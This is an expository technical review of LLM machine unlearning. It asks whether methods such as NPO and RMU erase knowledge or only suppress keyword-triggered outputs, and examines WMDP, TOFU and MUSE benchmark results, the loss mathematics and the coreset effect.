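# Whether Unlearning Removes Knowledge from Language Models or Only Suppresses Keyword-Triggered Outputs

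## What unlearning is meant to do and how it is scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it has learned without retraining it from scratch. There are legal and safety reasons to want this for large language models. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, authors and newspapers have sued over copyrighted text in training data, and developers don't want their models to help anyone with dangerous biology or computer intrusion. Training a new model without the offending documents is too expensive to do for each request, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that alter the existing model. Researchers still disagree about whether these methods remove the knowledge or only teach the model to fail when certain words or topics appear.

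A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine those probabilities. Between input and prediction, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text, which changes the weights somewhat.

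Most unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual aim, and it uses two bodies of text. The forget set consists of the texts that define what the model should unlearn, for instance the Harry Potter novels. The retain set consists of texts that keep the model's other abilities intact during the process. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write the common objective as a sum to be minimised (a coreset is a small part of the forget set that gives about the same measured unlearning as the whole):

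$$\text{forget loss on the forget set} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{retain loss on the retain set}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the retain loss stays low while the model remains good at the retain set, and λ sets their relative weight. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of forget-set text relative to the original model, while Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes hidden states on that text towards a random vector. Training is usually short, often about one pass through the forget set, because the forget loss drives the model away from its original state and a long run can wreck it. The forget loss measures what the model does on particular texts, not what it knows, so a change to the weights can lower the loss without removing knowledge, for example by making the model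 fail whenever it detects the topic.

### Removal, suppression and the retrained model

Removal means nobody can obtain the knowledge from the model's outputs, hidden states or weights. Suppression means the model stops showing the knowledge under some conditions but still holds it. A suppressed model may fail to answer a question about Harry's aunt but answer correctly when someone rewords it.

Removal is awkward to establish because it is an absence. Researchers therefore lean on a reference, the retrained model, which is a model trained without the forget set. It shows what ignorance of those texts looks like, including whatever such a model can still guess or has picked up elsewhere. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper which complains that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", state the standard formally. Training has random elements, so training without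 the forget set yields a whole distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned models to follow that same distribution. Approximate unlearning allows a gap of at most τ:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained model, and 𝓛 is the distribution of each. The distance may compare weights or behaviour on some collection of prompts. Comparing behaviour takes less compute but is much weaker, since two models can agree on every prompt in the collection and differ on another.

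Faithfulness is how close an unlearned model is to a reference model, so its meaning depends on which reference is used. Pal and colleagues use a model unlearned with the full forget set. A model could match that reference perfectly and still be far from the retrained model, because unlearning with the full forget set may itself only suppress the knowledge.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026), adds a level between suppression and removal. Behavioural suppression means the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompting. Representation-level attenuation means the hidden states carry a weakened trace and partial recovery remains possible. True forgetting means the model matches one trained without the forget set, in both outputs and internal representations. Behavioural suppression protects against attackers who can only send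 ordinary prompts. Attenuation makes recovery harder for attackers who also know the model's architecture and can, say, train it a little further. Only true forgetting withstands attackers with full access to the weights, and none of the methods reviewed achieves it. By the definitions above, attenuation still counts as suppression because a trace of the knowledge remains.

### The dispute over the goal

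Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for methods whose result is equivalent to a model retrained without the data, and call everything else suppression, editing, refusal or alignment. Their best argument is that a model can stop reproducing data but keep the skills it learned from them. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and must later unlearn them. A model that declines to reproduce the solutions passes the usual tests, yet it may keep the general mathematical ability it gained from them. A retrained model would lack that ability unless other data had taught it. They add that many requests to "forget" are undefined until someone writes a policy. Forgetting Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations, and the training data don't determine which.

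Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, define the goal of unlearning without reference to a retrained model. The unlearned model should give low probability to the answers in the forget set and to paraphrases of them, and should otherwise behave as before. Their method also makes the model refuse when someone asks about the unlearned material. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression. They hold that suppression may be enough in a commercial product if the model does not reproduce the target under expected use, but they think legal duties to delete data may require more.

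The two surveys disagree on particular cases. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression insufficient for hazardous knowledge but sufficient for copyrighted text, where the typical complainant has only outside access to the model and must show that it reproduces a passage. Ren and colleagues say suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. The disagreement seems to depend on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model through its own interface can monitor extraction attempts and patch the weaknesses it finds. Once anyone can download the model, that monitoring is gone, and the safety of a suppressed fact depends on how hard it is to recover by the easiest available method.

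Yoon and colleagues concede that keeping a model from answering is often enough for an application. They also respond to the objection that frontier models are too expensive to retrain, saying that researchers can name a substitute, such as rerunning only the final training stage, and state what it approximates. A harder objection, for which they cite *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), is that the retrained model may still answer the question because documents outside the forget set contain the same fact. They accept this and reply that a correctly unlearned model ought to know the fact if authorised data contain it. The reply is consistent, but it means that comparison with a retrained model can only show whether the influence of certain documents is gone, while for hazardous knowledge what matters is whether the model still knows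 the fact.

Common methods may also be unable to reach the standard at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only gradients from the forget set. They trained one copy of a linear model with more parameters than it needs on dataset A and then B, and another copy on B and then A. They then applied identical steps of gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with the gradient's sign reversed, to both. They proved that, from some step onward, the squared distance between the two models' predictions is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where t counts the steps and ρ is a positive number. Because this distance grows without limit, the two models cannot both stay close to a single retrained model.

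The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Squared error is unbounded, so gradient ascent will move even one linear model arbitrarily far from any target if it runs long enough, and practitioners stop early for much the same reason. The experiments are therefore the more important evidence. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets with gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified version of NPO. The orders gave different results within one pass. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20 percentage points between them, and unlearning was generally slowest where the model had learned the forget set last. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use a retain set, so their result does not cover the objective with the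 λ term. But without knowing a model's training history, nobody can guarantee that a method that uses only the forget set will make it match the retrained model.

### WMDP and TOFU

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence, and they differ in how closely they match the retraining standard. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) matches it least. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*TULIP*, 2026). The forget texts are biomedical papers and passages from GitHub. Pal and colleagues define unlearning effectiveness (UE) as 100% minus accuracy on these questions. A model that guesses gets a quarter of them right, so a UE of 75% is chance level and the best available sign that the model lacks the knowledge. A score well above 75% would be suspicious, since a model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it so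 reliably.

In their tests, RMU raised the UE of Zephyr-7B-β, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 35.35% to 69.46% on the biology questions. Utility, meaning how well the model still performs on knowledge it should keep, was measured as accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. It fell only from 58.48% to 57.48%. These scores don't establish whether the knowledge was removed, because a model that has lost it scores 75%, and so does one that produces noise whenever biology comes up. The benchmark includes no retrained model that would help distinguish the two cases, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a measure of suppressed capability.

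TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has a retrained model for comparison. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the models can learn these facts only from the fine-tuning data, so producing a retrained model requires only another round of fine-tuning without the authors to be unlearned.

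The main score rests on a truth ratio. For each question, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the correct answer and several false answers in the same form. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction; a false answer has her writing romance. The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of the false answers}}{\text{probability of the paraphrased correct answer}}$$

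with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the model gives the false answers 0.1 on average and the true one 0.4, the ratio is 0.25 and the model plainly favours the truth, whatever it writes when someone asks. This catches a model that has stopped saying "historical fiction" and still finds it the likeliest answer. Maini and colleagues then compare all the ratios from the unlearned model with all those from the retrained model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value of the test is the "forget quality". A high value means that the test cannot tell the two models apart.

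None of the four methods tested on TOFU passed the customary threshold of 0.05 when unlearning two authors. Some passed when unlearning more authors, but the resulting models were no longer usable. Utility on TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low number makes the whole score low.

Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, and with only 40 questions about two authors, the test could miss a moderate one. Pal and colleagues left TOFU out of their experiments because p-values above 0.1 hardly distinguish one method from another.

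### MUSE and the example of the Harry Potter books

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) from real text, with one version using BBC news articles and another, MUSE-Books, using the Harry Potter novels. In MUSE-Books, the novels are the forget set and articles from a fan encyclopaedia are the retain set. Lee and colleagues started with ICLM-7B, a model whose original training data did not include the novels. They fine-tuned one copy on both the novels and the articles to produce the model to be unlearned, and another on the articles alone to produce the retrained model.

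Two of the scores use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Its L variant finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The verbatim memorisation score compares the model's continuation of a passage's opening with the real continuation. The knowledge memorisation score compares the model's answers to questions about the books with the correct answers, and the utility score does the same for questions about the fan encyclopaedia. A wrong answer can still score well if it shares enough words with the correct one. One sample question about the books asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the correct answer is "There's more in the frying pan." The wrong answer "There's more in the oven" shares four words in order and would score about 0.73 out of 1 on the balanced version of the measure.

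The third score, privacy leakage, asks whether one can still tell that the books were in the training data. It uses a statistic called Min-K% Prob, the average log-probability of the least likely tokens in a passage, since text from the training data tends to contain fewer tokens that the model finds very improbable. Lee and colleagues measure how well the statistic separates the forget set from comparable unseen text (the AUC, where 0.5 is coin-tossing) and express the result relative to the retrained model:

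$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC of unlearned model} - \text{AUC of retrained model}}{\text{AUC of retrained model}}$$

A score of zero is ideal. A large negative score means the books still look like training data, while a large positive score means unlearning has made them abnormally improbable, which also reveals that the model was trained on them. The remaining criteria concern larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

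Pal and colleagues report these figures for MUSE-Books, with the leakage ratio, like the rest, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.56 | 58.32 | −56.32 | 67.01 |
| Retrained model | 14.30 | 28.90 | 0.00 | 74.50 |
| NPO, full forget set | 0.00 | 0.00 | −31.02 | 31.33 |
| RMU, full forget set | 5.38 | 18.72 | −16.98 | 40.34 |

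NPO looks perfect in the first two columns by MUSE's standard, which treats lower scores as better. Lee and colleagues also count scores below the retrained model's as successful unlearning. But the retrained model has never seen the novels and still scores 14.30 and 28.90. Any fluent continuation of an English sentence will share some words with the true one, and the encyclopaedia articles give the model a good deal of information about Harry's world. In TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 out of 1 on ROUGE recall before any training on the invented authors, when it had no information about them.

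Removing the influence of the novels should therefore lower the model's scores to about 14 and 29, and no further. The retrained model has none of that influence and still scores above zero, so the further fall to zero must have another cause. Either the model has learned to produce nothing recognisable when it meets text that looks like Harry Potter, or unlearning has damaged abilities that it had from other sources. Utility fell from 67.01 to 31.33, while retraining without the novels raised it to 74.50, which suggests at least some damage. *GROM* (2026) notes that the encyclopaedia and the novels are hard to separate because they concern the same fictional universe. A reaction to the topic would therefore hurt both. In Lee and colleagues' own run of NPO without a retain loss, utility on the same benchmark was also zero, so that model had stopped working, at least on everything the benchmark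 tested, rather than forgetting Harry Potter in particular.

However, NPO's privacy leakage score of −31.02 means that it has kept more than half of the original model's signal that the books were in the training data. Its answers show less knowledge of the novels than those of a model that never read them, but its token probabilities still indicate that it was trained on them. Suppression would be expected to produce this pattern, but the score is uncertain evidence. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob depends on the choice of evaluation texts and can vary widely between random samples.

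Matching the retrained model's score doesn't establish removal either. On the news version of MUSE, Pal and colleagues found that RMU nearly matched the retrained model on two measures, bringing verbatim memorisation to 21.00, against 20.75 for the retrained model, and privacy leakage to 1.80. But the RMU model scored 54.68 on questions about the articles, compared with 33.32 for the retrained model.

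## How two common methods change the model, token by token

Benchmark scores measure an unlearned model's answers, and many different changes to the weights could produce the same scores. The loss functions of NPO and RMU narrow down the possible changes, because they determine which probabilities or hidden states training targets and how strongly.

### NPO and its brake

NPO grew out of gradient ascent, which lowers log π_θ(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a text y after a prompt x. A logarithm has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering it long after the text has become extremely improbable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU's fictional authors. Utility soon fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish, a failure the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

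Their remedy adapts a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and uses forget-set texts as the rejected ones. Let r be the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

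Training averages this loss over the forget set. The developer chooses β, a positive number. r starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds.

To see how hard the loss pushes, one differentiates it with respect to log r, using the fact that r^β is the exponential of β log r:

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{NPO}}}{d \log r} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta\, r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

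The original model stays fixed, so log r and log π_θ(y|x) change by the same amount. The gradient of NPO is therefore the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight 2r^β/(1+r^β). With β = 0.1, the weight is 1 at r = 1, about 0.77 when the text has become a hundred times less probable (r = 0.01), and about 0.18 at r = 10⁻¹⁰.

NPO is gradient ascent with updates that shrink as the text becomes less probable. A smaller β weakens this effect, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

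All the tokens in a text share this one weight, whereas some later methods deliberately weight tokens differently. Because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, very different changes can produce the same r. In a 200-token passage, r falls to about 10⁻¹⁰ if every token becomes 11% less probable. It falls just as far if a single token, such as a name, drops from a probability of 0.3 to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and the other 199 stay the same. In both cases the weight on the entire passage shrinks by more than four fifths, so NPO can slow down on a passage after the probability of only one word has changed.

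### Which tokens NPO pushes hardest

Within a passage, the push still differs from token to token. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for every candidate token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If z is the logit of the token that really comes next and p its probability, then

$$\log p = z - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

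The gradient on a token's own logit is therefore the shared weight times 1 − p. Suppose a model reading a story gives a probability of 0.98 to the "of" in "in front of" and 0.3 to the name of the character standing there. At the start of unlearning, the gradient is 0.02 for "of" and 0.7 for the name, which is 35 times as large. The effect on the probabilities is even more unequal. If training could adjust the logits directly, the fall in log p would be roughly proportional to the square of 1 − p, so it would be about a thousand times as large for the name as for "of".

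This push doesn't weaken as the name becomes improbable. At p = 0.01, the factor is still 0.99. Zhang and colleagues use the same calculation to explain the collapse under gradient ascent, where an example the model has already unlearned still contributes a full-size gradient. Under NPO, only the shared weight reduces that gradient.

In NPO, 1 − p measures how unpredictable a word is, whatever its subject, so the method does not single out keywords. "Potter" after "Harry" is almost certain and gets hardly any push, while an unexpected adverb gets a lot. The difference in push between words may also be small for text that a model has memorised. Before unlearning, the MUSE-Books model reproduced the novels almost word for word, so it presumably gave high probabilities to the names as well.

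A model doesn't have a separate adjustable weight for each logit in each sentence, so it can lower the probability of a name only by changing how its layers process the preceding words. "Harry" and "Potter" may therefore matter more as cues than as targets. The model barely changes its prediction of "Potter", but it may learn to predict later words badly once "Potter" has appeared.

The retain loss probably further concentrates the changes on names and facts. In NPO it is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, so it helps restore the model's predictions of whatever appears there. That will almost always include common phrases such as "in front of", but rarely the name of an invented author's father. When Zhang and colleagues unlearned 20 of TOFU's 200 authors, they were surprised that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility. At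 a weight of 5, forget quality fell again. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence templates while the NPO term works on the specific facts. This explanation fits TOFU well, since answers about the retained authors follow much the same templates as answers about the unlearned ones.

### RMU and its single target

NPO acts on output probabilities and RMU on hidden states, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) summarises the difference. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU together with the WMDP questions. They pick one fairly early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B-β, and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. If h(t) is the hidden state of token t at that layer, h₀(t) the same token's hidden state in the original model, and n the number of tokens in a text, the loss is

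$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{forget text}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{forget loss}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{retain text}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain loss}}$$

averaged over the texts in each set. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α plays the part of λ in the general objective. For Zephyr, Li and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, and took Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

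The forget loss pulls each hidden state towards c·u in proportion to its distance from that point, whatever the token means. It has no factor like 1 − p, so the pull does not depend on how predictable the token is. In a passage from Harry Potter, "the" is as much a target as "Hogwarts". *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this type as "feature-agnostic", meaning they disturb hidden states without regard to what the parts of those states encode.

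The target is a random direction, not a representation of ignorance. An earlier version of the method steered hidden states in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after finding that the choice of direction made no difference and that the benefit came from making the hidden-state vectors longer. Later layers have trouble processing vectors of abnormal length. In Yi-34B, a larger model, the vectors for forget-set text grew abruptly in length after about 200 training steps.

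### Why the change may settle on distinctive words

RMU makes conflicting demands on common words, because "the" occurs in forget texts and retain texts alike. Suppose some hidden state arises equally often in both, and training could put it anywhere. The loss would then be lowest at

$$h = \frac{c\,u + \alpha h_0}{1+\alpha}$$

With α = 1,200, that is less than a thousandth of the way from the original state to the target. Nothing constrains a hidden state that arises only in forget texts, so it can move all the way to the target.

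To lower the forget loss on "the", the model therefore has to process the word differently in the forget and retain sets. It can do this because each layer's attention mechanism lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state of "the" some words after "Hogwarts" can differ from that of "the" in an article about railways. A simple solution would be to respond strongly to words that are frequent in the forget set and rare in the retain set, such as "Hogwarts" and "Hermione", and use attention to carry that response to later tokens. NPO with a retain loss encourages a similar solution.

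This concentration on distinctive words is an inference from the losses, neither of which requires it. A model could also separate the two sets by style or by the overall meaning of a passage. The inference does fit the finding in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords and behaves almost like a switch, distorting the hidden states of all later tokens once the model detects a concept from the forget set.

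Li and colleagues checked how selective RMU is by measuring the model's hidden states on general biology papers that they hadn't used in training. The hidden states stayed close to their original length. But the researchers had used keywords to filter out papers on the topics to be unlearned. A model that reacts only to keywords would give the same result, so the check can't show whether the model reacts to keywords or to meaning.

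Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* that unlearning follows deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns. They masked randomly chosen tokens in each WMDP forget text before unlearning, and RMU and NPO worked about as well as before until roughly 30% of the tokens were masked. Having a language model reword the texts also made little difference. These experiments show that exact wording is unimportant, but they are weaker evidence about keywords, because many keywords survive both changes. If a name occurs ten times in a passage, an average of seven occurrences will remain after 30% of tokens are masked, and a faithful paraphrase of a Harry Potter chapter would still mention Harry, Ron and Hermione throughout.

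### Nonsense, false answers and ignorance

Many unlearned models produce gibberish rather than wrong answers. Pal and colleagues gave an RMU model the openings of biomedical passages from its forget set. One continuation consists of backslashes and quotation marks around the words "Amy, there". Another repeats the string "ninway.tnx" between rows of hash signs. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 7.33 to 7.10 after RMU. The model can therefore still write, and whether it breaks down depends on its input.

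Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain the nonsense mathematically. They assume that RMU has succeeded completely, so that every token of a forget text has the hidden state c·u plus a small random error ε. Write g for everything the later layers do and W for the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. For a small error,

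$$\text{logits} \approx W\left(g(cu) + \nabla g(cu)^{\top}\varepsilon\right)$$

The first term is the same for every passage and the second is noise, so the model's prediction of the next token hardly depends on the preceding ones, and the model has little basis for assigning any candidate a high probability. How far this applies to a real model depends on how close it gets to the target. According to the same work, RMU becomes less effective in middle and later layers, where hidden states are often already longer than c.

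By contrast, a model that was never trained on the text hasn't learned what Harry's aunt is called, but it has learned that aunts have names and that a name fits in this place, so it writes a fluent sentence with the wrong name. Its hidden states for "aunt" and "school" also remain distinct. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a milder objective than RMU's. It requires only that the final hidden states carry no information about the next token, so they may still differ from one another, for example between an actor and a literature professor. RMU meets this requirement in the most extreme way, by collapsing the states to a single point.

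A model trained with NPO and a retain loss can answer much more like one that never learned the facts. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that such models typically kept the form of the right answer but filled in the wrong names or facts, whereas methods based on gradient ascent often produced gibberish. When the task was to forget 20 fictional authors, only NPO with a retain loss, among the methods tested, kept forget quality above the 0.05 threshold while preserving most of the model's utility.

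Even so, the NPO loss doesn't refer to a retrained model or stop at the probabilities one would give. Suppose the original model gives an author's name a probability of 0.3, and a model that never saw the author would give it 0.003. When the unlearned model reaches 0.003, r is 0.01 and, with β = 0.1, the loss still pushes the probability down with 77% of its initial force. If training goes on, the name becomes less probable than it would be in a model that never saw the author. A developer therefore has to know when to stop, and the same stopping point won't suit every fact in the forget set.

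Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that NPO and RMU come to much the same thing in spite of these differences. If one adds a small random vector with variance μ in each direction to a hidden state z, the expected loss on the forget text is approximately

$$\ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal. They assume that the loss curves upwards around z, which makes this sum positive. Randomising hidden states therefore raises the loss on the forget set, as NPO does directly. The derivation is only suggestive for RMU, because it requires a small disturbance and RMU's is large. It also runs in one direction: it doesn't prove that NPO works by adding noise to hidden states, for which they offer an experiment instead.

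### What three accounts predict

Both losses can fall in several ways, and the literature offers three main accounts of what actually happens. They make different predictions.

The most favourable account of unlearning is that it erases facts. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a fact might be stored. Each layer contains a feed-forward block with two main steps. The first responds to a pattern in the hidden state, such as "Harry's aunt", and the second adds the information associated with it, such as "Petunia". Erasing the fact would mean breaking that association wherever it occurs. Fang, Zhang and colleagues believe existing methods often produce random or incoherent answers because these methods can't alter the stored knowledge precisely enough. RMU changes feed-forward blocks in only three layers, and for that reason Li and colleagues, who developed it, concede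 that it may obfuscate knowledge more than unlearn it.

According to the keyword account, the model keeps the associations but has learned to fail when certain words appear. Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model.

The third account is topic-wide disruption, in which the model recognises the subject from many clues together and does badly on all of it, including parts absent from the forget set. RMU has side effects of this sort. When Li and colleagues used it to make Zephyr unlearn professional and international law, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they made the model unlearn school economics instead, accuracy on econometrics fell by only 4.4 points. Jurisprudence probably shares more vocabulary with the other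 legal subjects than econometrics does with school economics, so the keyword account can also explain these figures.

| Test | Erased facts | Keyword trigger | Topic-wide disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an unlearned fact that avoids the distinctive words | Model fails | Model answers correctly | Model fails if it still recognises the topic |
| Arithmetic problem about a café called "Hogwarts" | No effect | Model fails | Little effect, since the rest of the problem is about something else |
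| Question about a related subject outside the forget set | No effect | Model fails only if the question contains a trigger word | Model does worse |
| Further training on unrelated text | Facts stay lost | Facts may return | Facts may return |
| Unlearning with only a few of the documents | Facts found only in the other documents survive | Works if the few documents contain the main keywords | Works if the few documents make the topic recognisable |

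These accounts could all be true of the same model, which could lose some associations, react to a handful of names and do somewhat worse on fantasy fiction in general. Keyword triggers and topic-wide disruption also differ by degree, since a model must recognise a topic partly from its words. The café problem is the better test of the boundary between them, because one distinctive word is its only sign of the topic.

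Unlearning with only a few documents distinguishes erasure from the other two accounts, though less cleanly than the table suggests. Li and colleagues designed RMU to generalise from limited samples to a whole field of knowledge, so a defender of erasure could argue that it erased facts missing from the sample along with the related facts in it. That argument becomes harder to maintain as the sample shrinks, because a few dozen documents mention only a small share of a field's facts but may well contain most of its common terms.

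## Unlearning with a small part of the forget set

In April 2025, Pal and colleagues found that unlearning with a random 5% of the forget set's documents usually gives about the same benchmark scores as unlearning with all of them. They call this the coreset effect. Their test is stricter than the masking experiments of Wang and colleagues, which kept part of every document.

### Results on WMDP

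WMDP comes with about 25,000 articles, but Li and colleagues used only the first 600 in each subject for RMU, and Pal and colleagues treated those 600 as the full forget set. They drew five random subsets at each of three sizes, 10%, 5% and 1% (60, 30 and 6 documents), and unlearned Zephyr-7B-β with each subset. The table gives UE, with MMLU accuracy in brackets. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five draws.

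| Method and subject | Before unlearning | All 600 documents | Random 10% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 35.35 (58.48) | 69.46 (57.48) | 72.43 ± 1.34 (56.66) | 72.03 ± 1.78 (56.69) |
| NPO, biology | 35.35 (58.48) | 74.11 (52.20) | 74.50 ± 1.22 (50.69) | 72.47 ± 1.23 (54.12) |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 55.51 (58.48) | 73.57 (57.85) | 73.96 ± 0.74 (57.95) | 73.32 ± 0.79 (57.89) |
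| NPO, cybersecurity | 55.51 (58.48) | 68.19 (56.79) | 68.21 ± 2.69 (56.88) | 67.19 ± 4.17 (57.23) |

With 30 biology documents, RMU reached a UE of 72.03, slightly above its score with all 600. NPO did slightly worse with 30 than with 600. Neither difference is much larger than the variation between draws, and the full-set figures are reported without a standard deviation, so there is no good reason to think the small subsets are better or worse. RMU still worked with 1% of the documents, while NPO needed about 5%. RMU also showed no loss at any subset size on arithmetic or on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model's answers are true. NPO's results on these tests were more erratic.

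Every unlearned model in the table scores between 67 and 75, and 75 is chance level. Even if a forget set removed the knowledge more thoroughly, the model could hardly score higher, so this measure is of little use for determining what the other 570 documents contribute.

### The training budget

The small subsets save documents but not computation. After a single pass, the usual length of an RMU run, the effect does not appear, and with 1% of the documents RMU needed more than 70 passes to catch up. Pal and colleagues therefore increased the number of passes as the subset shrank, which kept the number of times the model saw a document constant:

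$$600 \times 1 = 60 \times 10 = 30 \times 20 = 6 \times 100 = 600$$

The full NPO run has 140 steps with four documents each, or 560 presentations, and the subset runs have the same number. On MUSE, however, only the RMU subset runs match the full run's number of presentations.

| Benchmark and method | Passes, full set | Passes, 10% | Passes, 5% | Presentations compared with the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
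| WMDP, RMU | 1 | 10 | 20 | Equal |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.93 | 9.33 | 18.67 | Equal |
| MUSE-Books, RMU | 1 | 10 | 20 | Equal |
| MUSE-Books, NPO | 1 | 7 | 8 | 70% and 40% |
| MUSE-News, RMU | 10 | 100 | 200 | Equal |
| MUSE-News, NPO | 10 | 5 | 12 | 5% and 6% |

The WMDP result therefore means that the variety of the documents matters little as long as the amount of training stays the same, which is a narrower claim than "5% of the data is enough". This is less surprising for RMU, which uses the same random target whatever the document is about. How much the model changes may depend on how many times it is shown documents, with their content determining only which inputs trigger the change.

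### Choosing the documents

A random subset might still be a poor one, so Pal and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing documents deliberately. GraNd picks the documents that push hardest on the weights. It scores a document z by the length of the gradient of the whole unlearning objective, averaged over ten passes of unlearning:

$$\text{score}(z) = \operatorname{average}_t \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_t}\left[\ell_f(z;\theta_t) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta_t)\right] \right\rVert$$

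Moderate sorts the documents into four clusters by their hidden states in the original model. It then selects the documents in each cluster whose distance from the centre is closest to the median, which avoids both the most typical documents and the outliers. Min-K% Prob, the statistic behind MUSE's privacy score, is used here with K set to 40 to find the documents the model has memorised best.

None of the selection methods consistently beats random choice. When NPO unlearned biology, Moderate gave a UE of 75.92 with 10% of the documents and 71.72 with 5%, while GraNd gave 71.54 and 75.19. The ranking reverses with the size of the subset, and each figure averages only two trials. Random subsets already come within about three points of chance level on biology, so selection methods have little room to improve on them. If the documents resemble one another, a small random subset is also likely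 to be representative. GraNd has the further drawback of requiring ten passes of unlearning to compute its scores.

Careful selection may protect utility even where it does not improve forgetting. With 5% of the biology documents, models unlearned with NPO had MMLU accuracy between 55.67 and 56.55 under all three selection methods, compared with 54.12 ± 0.56 for random subsets.

### Weaker results on MUSE

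Verbatim memorisation of the Harry Potter novels follows the same pattern as WMDP. RMU reduced it to 5.38 with the full text and 4.01 with a random 5%, and NPO reduced it to zero in both cases. With RMU, utility was higher after unlearning with the random 5% than with the full text (54.62 compared with 40.34), but it was only 33.92 when the 5% was selected with the Moderate method.

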